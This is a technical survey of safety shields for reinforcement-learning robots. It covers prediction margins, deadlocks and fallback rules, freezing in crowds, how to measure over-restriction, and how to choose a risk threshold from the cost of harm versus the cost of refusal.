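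The shield first checks whether the robot is close enough to danger for one step to matter. If not, it lets the agent act. Otherwise it samples several actions from the agent's policy, predicts the result of each, and scores each action by subtracting a margin from its predicted safety measure. Adaptive conformal inference sets this margin from recent prediction errors, aiming for 2% of errors to exceed the bound. The robot then takes one of the actions with the highest positive scores, or the best available one if no score is positive.

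The experiments used two simulated robots on four tasks. During training, gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia varied between 0.3 and 1.7 times their standard values. In testing, they were between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5 times those values, and there were more obstacles. The shield, together with a training objective that discourages risky actions, kept violations low in all four tasks and still earned competitive rewards. The comparison methods balanced violations and rewards less well, although they received the true values of the hidden properties. The full safety check ran in 7% to 29% of steps and increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%.

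The properties changed only between episodes, so the experiments show that the shield can cope with unfamiliar conditions, but not how it would handle a floor that ices over halfway through a trip. Right after the floor ices over, the recent transitions are ones recorded before the ice formed, so both the weights and the margin are out of date.

The theoretical bound is also limited. It caps the long-run share of unsafe steps at δ + ε̄ (1 − δ), where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin and ε̄ accounts for the steps in which the robot finds no safe action. With δ = 2% and ε̄ = 5%, the bound is 6.9%. But the designer doesn't know ε̄ in advance. The proof also assumes that the margin covers the error with probability 98% at each step, while adaptive conformal inference ensures 98% coverage only on average over time.

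A designer who knows more about the physics can get a stronger guarantee. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let experts write a shield with unknown parameters, such as a braking force, which are then inferred statistically while the system runs. The guarantee is probabilistic and covers every step from data to action.

Until the model is accurate again, the margin has to cover its errors. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simple rule for this period. A robot crosses a grid of ice with holes, and at some point the ice changes so that each move carries the robot one cell farther than before. As soon as a prediction is wrong, the shield also forbids all cells around each hole, out to a distance proportional to the prediction error. Meanwhile, the model retrains on new data. The extra distance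 returns to zero after a set number of correct predictions in a row. This rule led to about a tenth as many violations as a shield that only updated its model.

### Better knowledge or a quiet period

A designer who uses the reset in *Fear Field* has to decide how many correct predictions to require before resetting the margin. A model that is wrong in one step out of 20 still makes 14 correct predictions in a row about half the time, so a designer who requires only 14 would often reset the margin while the model still fails regularly.

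A designer can justify shrinking a margin if the new data would probably have looked different had the margin still been necessary. Suppose the dock robot works through two dry weeks and records a million steps without a large error. If the margin was there because nobody had measured the wheels' ordinary slip, these steps are excellent evidence, and the designer can reduce the margin. But they add nothing if the margin was there for wet floors, because the robot never drove on one. If one day in ten is wet and the weather on different days is independent, two weeks without rain occur 23% of the time.

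For conditions that change from day to day, the designer should therefore count days rather than steps. If one day in ten is wet, it takes 29 independent days to be 95% sure of including at least one wet day. For a condition that occurs on one day in 100, it takes 299. Real weather takes longer to sample because similar days cluster. If the robot started in March, it could finish its 299 days by late December without meeting any ice.

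A correctly certified margin can also become too small later. Trakas and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated daily losses on a share, where the margin is the largest loss that the designer plans for. On day 725, their test certified a margin of 2.3%, with a limit of 5% on the probability of a larger loss. The probability was below 5% at that time, but it later rose above the limit again, so a designer who had adopted the margin permanently would have exceeded the limit.

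The absence of accidents is weaker evidence that a smaller margin would be safe than small prediction errors are. A robot that stays 20 cm from the drop will not fall even if its predictions are regularly off by 10 cm, so a clean record shows only that the present margin works. The designer should look at prediction errors, and only at those measured in places and at speeds that the smaller margin would newly allow. If there are no such measurements, the next step is a supervised test close to the edge, with a tether or with a line of tape in place of the drop.

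Widening a margin requires much less evidence than narrowing one. If an unnecessary increase delays the robot by a few minutes, but failing to make a necessary one leads to a fall, a single error above the assumed bound is enough reason to return to the larger margin while the designer finds out what caused the error.

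## When no action passes the margin: deadlocks and fallback rules

Returning to a larger margin after an error has little downside only if the robot can still do its job with that margin. Suppose the dock robot is 0.5 m wide and the shortest way to the lorry leads through a passage 1.2 m wide. Driving down the middle, the robot has 0.35 m free on each side, so it can get through with a buffer of 0.34 m but not with one of 0.36 m.

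Under the barrier condition with γ = 0.1, the buffer is ten times the assumed prediction error, so the passage closes when the designer raises that error from 3.4 to 3.6 cm. If a trip takes one minute through the passage and three minutes by another route, the robot then makes a third as many deliveries. Increases up to 3.4 cm barely affect deliveries, so testing only 1, 2 and 3 cm would not reveal the drop. Designers can identify such closures before choosing a margin by listing the narrowest place on each route and calculating the buffer that closes it, which is half the difference between the passage's width and the robot's.

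### Three kinds of deadlock

A deadlock occurs when the shield allows no action, or only actions that make no progress. The passage can produce three kinds of deadlock, which need different remedies.

Sometimes no shield can be built. If the safety requirement includes reaching the lorry and the passage is the only route, no policy meets it with a buffer of 0.36 m. Galesloot and colleagues define their shield only for risk limits that at least one action meets in every state. Too little data, like too large a buffer, can make a shield impossible, as in the slippery Pacman game.

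Even when a shield exists, some reachable state may have no allowed action. Suppose the robot is in the middle of the passage, with 35 cm free on each side, when the designer raises the margin c to 4 cm. The barrier condition now requires a predicted distance of at least 0.9 × 35 + 4 = 35.5 cm on each side. The two distances always add up to 70 cm, so no action passes, not even standing still.

In the third kind, the shield allows some actions, but none that helps the robot do its task. A robot waiting outside the closed passage may stand, turn or drive away, but it can't get to the lorry.

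| Deadlock | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| No shield can be built | The construction fails before the first run, or the worst-case risk from the starting state exceeds the limit |
| A state has no allowed action | The set of allowed actions is empty, or the optimiser finds no solution |
| No allowed action makes progress | The set is not empty, but the robot stands still or revisits the same places while the shield keeps refusing the same proposal |

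*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines a multi-robot deadlock as a state in which all velocities and control inputs are zero and no robot has cleared the unsafe region. A designer can search logs for this pattern, such as robots that stand still for ten seconds away from their goals. This search misses robots that drive in circles, so the designer should also count repeated visits to the same place.

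### Recoverable sets

A designer can rule out empty action sets by allowing only actions that lead to a recoverable state, from which the backup policy can keep the system safe. The backup policy has to bring the system into a region and keep it there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) calls this region the terminal set. For the dock robot, it could be all states in which the robot is at rest on the floor. If the robot drives towards the drop at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs half a metre to stop, so its state is recoverable only if the drop is farther away than that.

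The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) makes this check and lets the backup act for one step if the agent's action doesn't pass. At least one action always passes, for the following reason:

1. In a recoverable state, the backup has a safe path of N steps into the terminal set.
2. After one step along this path, N − 1 safe steps remain, and the backup can add another inside the terminal set. The new state is therefore recoverable too.
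3. The backup's action thus passes the check. Any other action that passes also leads to a recoverable state, where the same argument applies again.

The argument depends on the robot starting in a recoverable state and the model predicting the next state correctly. If predictions can be wrong by up to ε, the designer may count a state as recoverable only if the backup works despite any error up to that size. Goodall and Belardinelli likewise build their margin into the check by requiring the whole ellipsoid around each predicted state to be safe. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random dynamics. Its backup first brings the system to a resting point, for example by braking, and then holds it there with a feedback controller.

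The argument fails if the designer adds the margin to the final check but not to the computation of the recoverable set. Suppose the designer computes the set for the real drop, and the shield also requires every next position to be at least 20 cm from the drop. A robot moving at 1 m/s, 55 cm from the drop, counts as recoverable because it can stop with 5 cm to spare. But when it has braked to a distance of 20 cm, it is still moving at 0.55 m/s. Braking would still take it closer than 20 cm, so the shield rejects every action, including braking. If the designer instead enlarges the unsafe set by 20 cm before computing the recoverable set, the shield makes the robot start braking 70 cm from the drop, and braking always passes the check.

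### Allowing the actions closest to the safest

Shields with a risk limit can run out of allowed actions even when their model is exact, because the limit applies to an average over outcomes. Suppose a robot that drives forward has a 10% chance of skidding and otherwise reaches the next cell safely. Even with the safest reaction, a skid ends in a fall 60% of the time. The risk of driving forward is therefore 6%, so a shield with a limit of 20% allows it. But if the robot skids, every action has a risk of at least 60%, and none meets the limit.

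If no action meets the risk limit, the shields of Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. both allow every action whose risk is at most κ above that of the safest one. Suppose that in the skid the worst-case risk is 60% for braking, 63% for steering inward and 80% for accelerating. With κ = 5 percentage points, the agent may brake or steer inward. With κ = 0, it may only brake, even if the three-point difference comes from noise in the data. Galesloot et al. set κ to 5 points for randomly generated MDPs and 2 points for Frozen Lake, both with a risk limit of 20%, and to 1 point for Pacman, with a limit of 1%.

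The risk limit no longer bounds the risk while this rule acts, and the theorem by Galesloot and colleagues doesn't apply. In the skid, the risk is three times the limit. The remaining bound is relative to the lowest worst-case risk the agent could achieve. Each decision adds at most κ to that risk, so ten decisions with κ = 5 points can add as much as 50 points.

Even this bound applies to worst-case risks, not true risks. If the data show that the risk is between 5% and 60% for braking and between 55% and 63% for steering, the rule allows both, although steering could be 50 percentage points riskier.

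The rule also makes the allowed risk jump at the limit. If the safest action has a risk of 19%, the shield allows risks up to 20%. If the safest action has a risk of 21%, the shield allows risks up to 26%, so the agent gets more freedom just as its situation becomes more dangerous. A small κ keeps the jump small. The designer should log every use of the rule, because the system is then running without its guarantee.

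An older approach compares each action with the safest one available in every state, not only when no action passes the margin. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proves that such a shield creates no new deadlocks, since the safest action always passes. In the version that Heck and colleagues analyse, a setting of 0.5 allows actions with up to twice the lowest achievable risk. If the lowest risk is 10%, the shield allows actions with up to 20% risk, and if it is zero, only risk-free actions.

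This version doesn't limit the total risk. In the three-stage task, it allows both risky actions because 19% is less than twice 10%, even though together they exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues also describe the setting as hard to tune.

The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall avoids empty action sets without giving up the limit. Before driving forward, the agent must assign the skid a budget of at least 60%. A skid has a probability of 10%, so this uses 6 of the agent's 20 percentage points. If the robot skids, braking is within the budget, and the limit for the whole trip still holds. A designer whose agent can handle budgets therefore doesn't need the κ rule.

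### Slack, stopping and handing over to a person

Barrier-function shields often use a slack variable w. The optimiser that picks the action may reduce the required distance by w, but its objective penalises the reduction. In the passage with c = 4 cm, the robot needs 0.5 cm of slack on each side to continue. The remaining 3.5 cm margin still protects it against prediction errors up to that size. Unlike a κ of 5 points, a slack of 0.5 cm directly measures how much protection the shield has given up, and the designer can cap it.

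A penalty that grows with the square of w is almost zero for the first millimetre, so the optimiser may use some slack even where an action passes without it. A penalty proportional to w avoids this if its weight is high enough.

Stopping preserves the full guarantee if the robot can come to rest safely and stay there. It is unsafe in three situations:

- The robot is too close to stop. As Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out, halting avoids a collision only if the distance is sufficient.
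- The system can't rest where it is. A drone needs thrust to stay in the air, and a walking robot may fall over if it freezes in the middle of a step.
- Something else is moving. A car that stops on a motorway or a level crossing is in more danger than one that drives on.

The designer can check whether stopping at a given place is safe by testing whether being at rest there is recoverable when everything else moves in the worst way the model allows.

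A person can use information missing from the model, for example that the passage is clear and the floor is dry. But if that person needs ten seconds to take over, the backup has to keep the robot safe for that long. Handing over therefore suits a robot that has stopped safely outside a closed passage, but not one that is skidding, because the person would take over too late.

### Stalls beside an obstacle

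A robot can get stuck even if the shield always leaves it an action. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gives an example in which a point robot that can move in any direction has to reach a goal at (0, 0). A round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). The controller tries to reduce the function (6x² + y²)/2, which is lowest at the goal. Staying out of the obstacle is a hard constraint, but the requirement to approach the goal has slack. A robot that starts at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, ends up stuck at the obstacle's edge, on the side farthest from the goal.

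When the robot is on top of the obstacle, the goal lies straight below it, and the shield cancels any downward motion. The robot would first have to move sideways to get around the obstacle. But the function weights sideways distance six times as heavily as vertical distance, so moving sideways would raise the function's value, and the controller pulls the robot back. With equal weights, the robot would slide off.

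A margin can create such a trap. With these weights and this position, the robot gets stuck on top of the obstacle only if the obstacle's radius is above 0.6. An obstacle of radius 0.5 also has a resting point on top, but the slightest push dislodges the robot. If the designer adds a buffer of 0.2, the effective radius becomes 0.7 and the robot stays stuck.

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) examine how common these unwanted equilibria are when a filter changes a given controller as little as possible and the controller alone would always reach its goal. They prove that the equilibria lie only on the boundary of the safe set, and that their positions don't depend on which barrier function describes the set or on how fast the filter lets that function fall. Changing γ therefore doesn't remove them. Adding a buffer moves the boundary and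 the equilibria with it.

In the plane, a single bounded obstacle always leaves at least one unwanted equilibrium. If these equilibria are all either stable or saddle points, which attract the robot only from particular directions, the saddle points outnumber the stable ones by exactly one. At best, there is a single saddle point, which stops the robot only if it approaches along one particular line. Mestres and colleagues also give less favourable examples. Every point along a flat stretch of boundary can be an equilibrium, and one nonconvex obstacle leaves a stable equilibrium whichever stabilising controller the designer chooses.

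A filtered system can also keep moving without ever reaching its goal. In one three-dimensional example, the system circles on the surface of a ball forever, no matter which barrier function and rate are chosen. In two dimensions, a high enough rate rules out such cycles, but it also makes the shield intervene later and more abruptly.

Reis and colleagues repair their controller by rotating the function it reduces whenever the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull towards the goal never points straight into the obstacle. They prove that no equilibria remain on the boundary of a convex safe-set function, and in their simulations every trajectory reached the goal. This is consistent with the later theorem because the rotation adds a state that the filters of Mestres and colleagues don't have.

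Another remedy is to train the controller with the filter in place, as in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026). Before training, a stable equilibrium on a round obstacle trapped the robot from a range of starting points. After training, all simulated trajectories reached the goal, and their pattern suggested that one unstable equilibrium remained, which is the best case the theory allows.

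Making the filter's correction stronger does not reliably fix a deadlock. For linear systems with one safety constraint, Mousavi and colleagues prove that multiplying the correction by any factor above 1 keeps the system safe, but it can make the system unstable. A designer should therefore check the logs for growing oscillations as well as standstills.

### Freezing in a crowd

Moving obstacles cause a similar problem, which Trautman and Krause described in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), one cause is that overly cautious predictions for nearby people can together block every path. The blocked area grows quickly with the prediction horizon. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) give the example of an obstacle that can move one cell per step.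 After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of a seven-by-seven grid.

A smaller margin prevents some deadlocks but not all. Even with a perfect prediction of each person's path, a robot can freeze if its planner doesn't model how people and robots make room for each other. But a shield that relies on people stepping aside needs enough margin to avoid hitting those who don't.

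Robots can also avoid places where they are likely to freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts pedestrians' paths, marks the zone where the robot could freeze or get in people's way, and steers the robot around it. In challenging scenes, this cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods.

When two robots block each other, the designer controls both of them. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026) gives the robots in each pair unequal settings to break the symmetry. It also adds barrier functions that encode progress towards intermediate points, such as waypoints in a corridor.

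van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering for Liveness*, turn progress itself into a requirement. Their filter guarantees that a system returns to a chosen set within a fixed time, and it changes the controller's actions only when the system would otherwise be late. They tested it on a racing drone that had to keep a beacon in view at regular intervals. On the dock, the set could be the loading bay and the time limit ten minutes. The guarantee requires that a timely return is possible, so it can't help if the margin has closed the only passage.

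### Choosing a safe action that helps the task

If the backup always brakes, the robot can get stuck in front of an obstacle, repeatedly starting and braking. Banerjee and colleagues try a planner before the backup. When the agent's action would lead to an unrecoverable state, the planner searches for the five actions that earn the most reward while keeping every state recoverable, counting the agent's estimate of the reward after those five steps. The robot then carries out the first action. If the planner finds no such sequence, the backup acts. The agent also learns from the planner's choices, so it needs less correction over time.

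They compared this method with the fixed backup on eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, using five training runs each. In the gate tasks, the robot has to pass through openings in rotating walls around the goal. The table shows results for the four hardest tasks and the average over all eight.

| Task | Interventions per episode, fixed backup | Interventions per episode, planner | Return, fixed backup | Return, planner |
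|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144 | 9 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two driven wheels | 145 | 105 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Two thick gates, free acceleration | 240 | 24 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick gates, two driven wheels | 106 | 18 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 90 | 21 | 7.3 | 11.9 |

The difference was small for the two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles, where results varied widely between runs. In the thick gates with free acceleration, the fixed backup pushed the robot back out of the first opening each time it tried to enter, and most agents never learned to get through. In many cases, interventions rose during training because the agent explored less and headed straight for the blocked path. If interventions rise while the reward stays flat, the agent may have stalled.

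The method assumes a perfect deterministic model. The planner maximises reward within the recoverable set, and nothing in its objective keeps it away from the set's edge, where a model error does the most harm. With an estimated model, the designer therefore has to build the margin into the recoverability check. Planning also took 0.4 seconds per step with unoptimised code, which is too slow for a shield that must select an action ten times per second.

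Jin and colleagues apply the same idea to robots on a grid whose surroundings have changed since training. When the learned route is no longer safe, their shield makes a temporary copy of the agent's value estimates for nearby cells. It then simulates how the agent and the shield would act together, updates the copy, and picks the action that now looks best. A conventional check still replaces any unsafe choice, so the safety guarantee stays the same.

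In one test world, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the other, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the number of steps to the goal as a multiple of the minimum, averaged over six starting cells in each world.

| Method | Blocked route | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that stops the robot | never arrives | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 0 | never arrives | 1.073 |
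| Predictive shield, horizon 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Agent retrained in the new world | 1.000 | 1.354 |

With a horizon of zero, the robot went back and forth in front of the obstacles. One step of prediction was enough for it to find a way around, though larger obstacles might need more. A second step shortened the path slightly but raised the computing time in the blocked world from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds per step. The researchers also let the robot take an occasional random safe action, which adds a few steps but helps it escape loops.

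Waiting at the gate was best only because the gate opened early. If it had stayed closed until step 7 or later, the robot should have gone round. A designer who doesn't know how long a blockage will last can have the robot wait for the time the detour would add to the trip, then send it round. If the detour adds a minute, the robot loses at most two minutes, and never more than twice what it would have lost if it had known when the blockage would end.

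## Measuring over-restriction and choosing a setting

To find out whether a margin is too large, a designer has to count the safe actions a shield refuses as carefully as accidents. If a shield refuses one safe action in six, the robot still arrives, only later, so the problem is harder to notice than a robot that waits forever at a closed gate.

### Six measurements

Suppose the dock robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. The shield refuses 95 of the unsafe actions and 90 of the safe ones. Its miss rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%, and its refusal rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%. The backup policy acts in 185 of the 1,000 steps, or 18.5%.

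If the agent later learns to propose only 10 unsafe actions per 1,000 steps, the same shield uses the backup in about 109 of those steps. Backup use has fallen by two fifths because the agent has improved, but the shield is as restrictive as before. A designer who tracks only interventions would wrongly attribute the drop to a better margin.

| Measurement | How to compute it | What can distort it |
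|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Unsafe actions accepted, divided by all unsafe actions proposed | The average can conceal a high rate for one kind of hazard |
| Refusal rate | Safe actions refused, divided by all safe actions proposed | It changes with the actions the agent proposes |
| Backup use | Share of steps or episodes in which the backup acts | It falls when the agent improves |
| Episodes stopped | Share of episodes that end with neither success nor failure | It depends on the time limit |
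| Reward lost | Reward under a shield built on the true model, minus reward under the tested shield | It looks small if the tested shield allows more risk |
| Violations per episode | Unsafe events, divided by episodes | It looks low if the robot hardly moves |

The refusal rate is the hardest to measure, because nobody sees what a refused action would have done. The designer can simulate the refused action followed by the backup, or apply the shield to logged actions with known outcomes. Logs recorded under the shield are not enough, since they contain only the outcomes of accepted actions.

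A designer can also build the filter to limit needless refusals. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that predicts the state after the proposed action, samples many ways to continue from there, and refuses only if all of them are unsafe. If 1% of the continuations it could draw were safe, 459 independent draws would miss them all only about 1% of the time, so a refusal is strong evidence that safe continuations are rare. This bound, which Park and colleagues call ε-restrictiveness, depends on how the filter draws its samples, so a safe route that it almost never samples has little effect on the bound. The bound also treats the model as exact, so it doesn't cover refusals caused by a margin for model error.

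### Equal miss rates and a fair reference

Any shield can refuse fewer safe actions if it accepts more unsafe ones, so a designer should set all shields to the same miss rate before comparing their refusals, and should use the rate planned for operation. Mootz and colleagues calibrated filters for a ball in a maze at several bounds α on the miss rate. At α = 2%, a filter that used the world model's latent refused 30% of safe actions, while one with a separately trained encoder refused 16%. At α = 20%, the first filter refused only 4% and the second about the same share, so a comparison there would not have shown the difference. Comparing the first filter at α = 20% with the second at α = 2% would have wrongly favored the first, because its bound allowed ten times as many misses.

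The designer also needs enough test runs to detect a difference in safety. *AnySafe* (2025) replayed 15 action sequences that sweep objects in one direction, with a filter calibrated at α = 10% and again at α = 1%. The stricter filter intervened earlier and kept the objects farther from the failure region, but they never entered it under either setting. The test therefore does not show whether the stricter setting is safer, since 15 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 18%.

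For reward, an agent with a shield built on the true probabilities is a better reference than an unshielded agent, which can earn its reward by being unsafe. In the gravity task of Brorholt and colleagues, the unshielded agent earned 30.4 and ended 99.2% of its episodes unsafely. With a shield built on the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.9 and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. With the default shield built on estimates, it earned 8.3 and was unsafe in 3.9%, so it earned 22.1 points less than the unshielded agent. Safety in this task requires giving up about 10.5 of those points even with a correct model, and no choice of margin can recover them. Better estimates or a better margin could reduce the remaining loss of 11.6 points.

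*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason for this choice of reference. It proves that an agent trained and run with a perfect filter can earn as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter blocks an action only if it could take the system out of the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever. Any lasting loss compared with that policy therefore comes from an imperfect filter or imperfect training.

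In tests on two simulated driving tasks, with five training runs each, one approximate filter simulated the backup before every action and had no violations. Agents trained with it earned at least as much reward as agents trained by two methods without a filter. The theorem requires failures to have probability zero, so for a shield with a risk limit, the nearest equivalent reference is a shield that uses the same limit and the true model.

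Even this reference can mislead a designer who looks only at reward. In the aircraft task of Brorholt and colleagues, the agent took more risk with the estimated shield than with the true-model shield, and so earned slightly more reward. The estimated shield mostly relied on its fallback rule, which applies when no action meets the risk limit. The designer should therefore report violations and use of the fallback rule alongside the reward.

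In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compared shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% against no shield. Their agent crosses a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, earning 1 for reaching the goal and losing 1 for slipping into the lava. On average over five runs, agents with either shield earned a high reward early and had few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Such failures are easy to miss on a reward curve, because an agent that slips into the lava in 5% of episodes and reaches the goal in the rest still earns 0.9 on average.

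When a limit ten times stricter still allows a high reward, the designer has little reason to choose the looser one. Testing another limit takes fairly little extra work, because the software calculates each action's risk once and applies the limit afterwards, although the agent has to train again. The software generates the shield's model from the environment's own description, so the model is exact. The experiment therefore helps designers choose a risk limit, but not a margin for model error.

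### Overlap and the cost of a poor representation

Two filters with the same miss rate can refuse different shares of safe actions, because one may lack information that separates safe from unsafe. Mootz and colleagues measure this with logged actions, each labelled safe or unsafe by its outcome. They group similar latent codes together and similar actions together. Each pair of a code group and an action group is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

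Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells of 50, 30 and 20, and the cells also contain 0, 1 and 5 unsafe actions, respectively. The overlap is 50%, because 50 of the 100 safe actions are in the second and third cells, which also contain unsafe actions.

The overlap is a lower bound on refusals for any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action in the data. The proof is short:

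1. To accept no unsafe action, the filter has to refuse every cell that contains one.
2. Refusing a cell means refusing all the safe actions in it too.
3. The safe actions in these cells are exactly the ones that the overlap counts, so the filter refuses at least that share.

A filter that refuses only these cells reaches the bound, so the bound can't be improved. The bound applies to the logged data, but on new data, such a filter for the separate encoder still accepted slightly more than 1% of unsafe actions.

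The experiment used the maze described earlier, where a planner pushes a ball and only the camera can detect the block. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows. Of the logged actions, 16.8% were unsafe.

The researchers compared three sources of information for the filter: the latent of an ordinary world model, which the planner also used; the latent of a world model trained to predict the safety labels as well; and a separate encoder trained only on those labels. They trained the same kind of small classifier on each and calibrated it at α = 2% with the conformal rule. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

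| | World model's latent | Latent also trained on safety | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Accepted among those unsafe because of the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Scene pairs with both decisions correct | 0% | 10% | 86% |

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error, but the separate encoder roughly halved the needless refusals. Meeting the target did not reveal the first filter's much higher miss rate for the block, because most unsafe actions involved walls, which that filter handled well. In every scene pair, this filter made the same decision for both scenes, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The same missing information therefore caused both needless refusals and accidents.

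A filter on the first latent can refuse fewer than 96% of safe actions despite the 96% overlap, because the trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell and the calibration allows it to miss 2% of unsafe actions. The overlap also depends on cell size. For the separate encoder, it rose to 52–54% with half as many code groups and fell to 37% with twice as many. A designer can use the overlap to compare encoders at the same resolution before building any filter, but not to predict a refusal rate.

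The researchers then ran the planner with each filter, including a reference filter that received the block's true position from the simulator. The first three columns below cover the 109 episodes with a reachable goal, and the last two cover all 150.

| Filter | Backup used | Stopped | Goals reached | Ended at a wall | Ended at the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
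| True state | 50% | 22% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| World model's latent | 79% | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent also trained on safety | 81% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 57% | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter and had far fewer contacts. The difference between 39% and 72% is much too large to be chance in 109 episodes. But the filters were no longer equally safe. With the separate encoder, about 7% of episodes ended in a contact, compared with 4% and 1% for the other two. The 2% target doesn't carry over to these runs, because a ball that stops early has fewer chances to hit anything, and because the calibration used random actions while the planner chose its actions to reach a goal.

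The results come from one maze and one type of world model, and the researchers trained each of the first two latents only once, so the small gap between those two may be noise. The reference filter also shows that over-restriction depends on more than the encoder. On the logged actions, a classifier with the true state refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The true state contains everything that determines safety, so the designer may need a better classifier as well as better information.

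### When a refusal is worth its cost

Once the designer knows how refusals and misses trade off, the choice between them depends on what each costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let q be the probability that a proposed action causes harm, H the cost of that harm and C the cost of refusing. Accepting the action costs q × H on average, and refusing it costs C. The shield should therefore refuse when

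q × H > C, or equivalently q > C/H.

If a fall costs H = 5,000 euros and a refusal costs C = 50 cents in lost time, the shield should refuse any action whose probability q of causing a fall is above 0.01%. In general, the threshold is 1/R, where R = H/C. If refusing costs something only when the action was safe, the expected cost of refusing is (1 − q) × C and the threshold becomes 1/(R + 1), which is almost the same for large R.

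A designer can also use the rule in reverse to check a risk limit. A limit of 20% per decision is the best choice only if a fall is about five times as bad as a refusal. That may be true of a bump into a padded wall, but hardly of a drop. A limit of 0.1% is the best choice if a fall is about 1,000 times as bad as a refusal.

The rule requires a correct probability of harm, and many danger scores don't provide one. In that case, the designer can compare the average cost of several calibrated settings. If u is the share of proposed actions that are unsafe, the cost per decision, in units of one needless refusal, is

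cost = u × α × R + (1 − u) × refusal rate.

Mootz and colleagues don't assign costs, but they report refusal rates at seven values of α, which is enough to illustrate the formula. With their share of unsafe actions, it becomes 0.168 × α × R + 0.832 × refusal rate.

| α | Separate encoder: safe actions refused | Cost, R = 10 | Cost, R = 30 | Cost, R = 100 | World model's latent: safe actions refused | Cost, R = 10 |
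|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 28.0% | 0.236 | 0.243 | 0.267 | 66.8% | 0.559 |
| 0.5% | 24.7% | 0.214 | 0.231 | 0.290 | 55.5% | 0.470 |
| 1% | 20.5% | 0.187 | 0.221 | 0.339 | 40.2% | 0.351 |
| 2% | 16.1% | 0.168 | 0.235 | 0.470 | 30.2% | 0.285 |
| 5% | 11.4% | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.935 | 19.5% | 0.246 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 0.228 | 0.564 | 1.740 | 10.5% | 0.255 |
| 20% | 4.4% | 0.373 | 1.045 | 3.397 | 4.1% | 0.370 |

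For the separate encoder, the best listed α is 2% if R is 10, 1% if R is 30 and 0.2% if R is 100. The designer doesn't need to know R precisely, since 2% remains the best listed value for any R from about 8 to 21. The result for R = 100 is less certain because 0.2% is the strictest value in the table, and a stricter one might be better. The 598 calibration episodes with an unsafe action are too few to support an α much below 0.2%, so the designer would need more data to find out.

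At R = 10, the best α is 5% for the world model's latent and 2% for the separate encoder. Lowering α from 5% to 2% reduces expected harm by 0.050 with either encoder, but it increases the loss from refusals by 0.039 with the separate encoder and by 0.089 with the world model's latent. Preventing each unsafe action takes more needless refusals with the worse representation, so its best setting accepts more unsafe actions. The same pattern appears at R = 30 and R = 100, where the best values for the world model's latent are 2% and 1%. At R = 1,000, every listed setting for this latent gives a higher loss than refusing every action, which gives 0.832. In that case, a designer should improve the encoder before adjusting the threshold.

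The calculation leaves out a lot, including how a planner's actions differ from random ones. If only 1% of a planner's proposals were unsafe and the refusal rates stayed the same, R would have to be 200 instead of 10 to lead to the same choice. In practice, the refusal rates would change as well.

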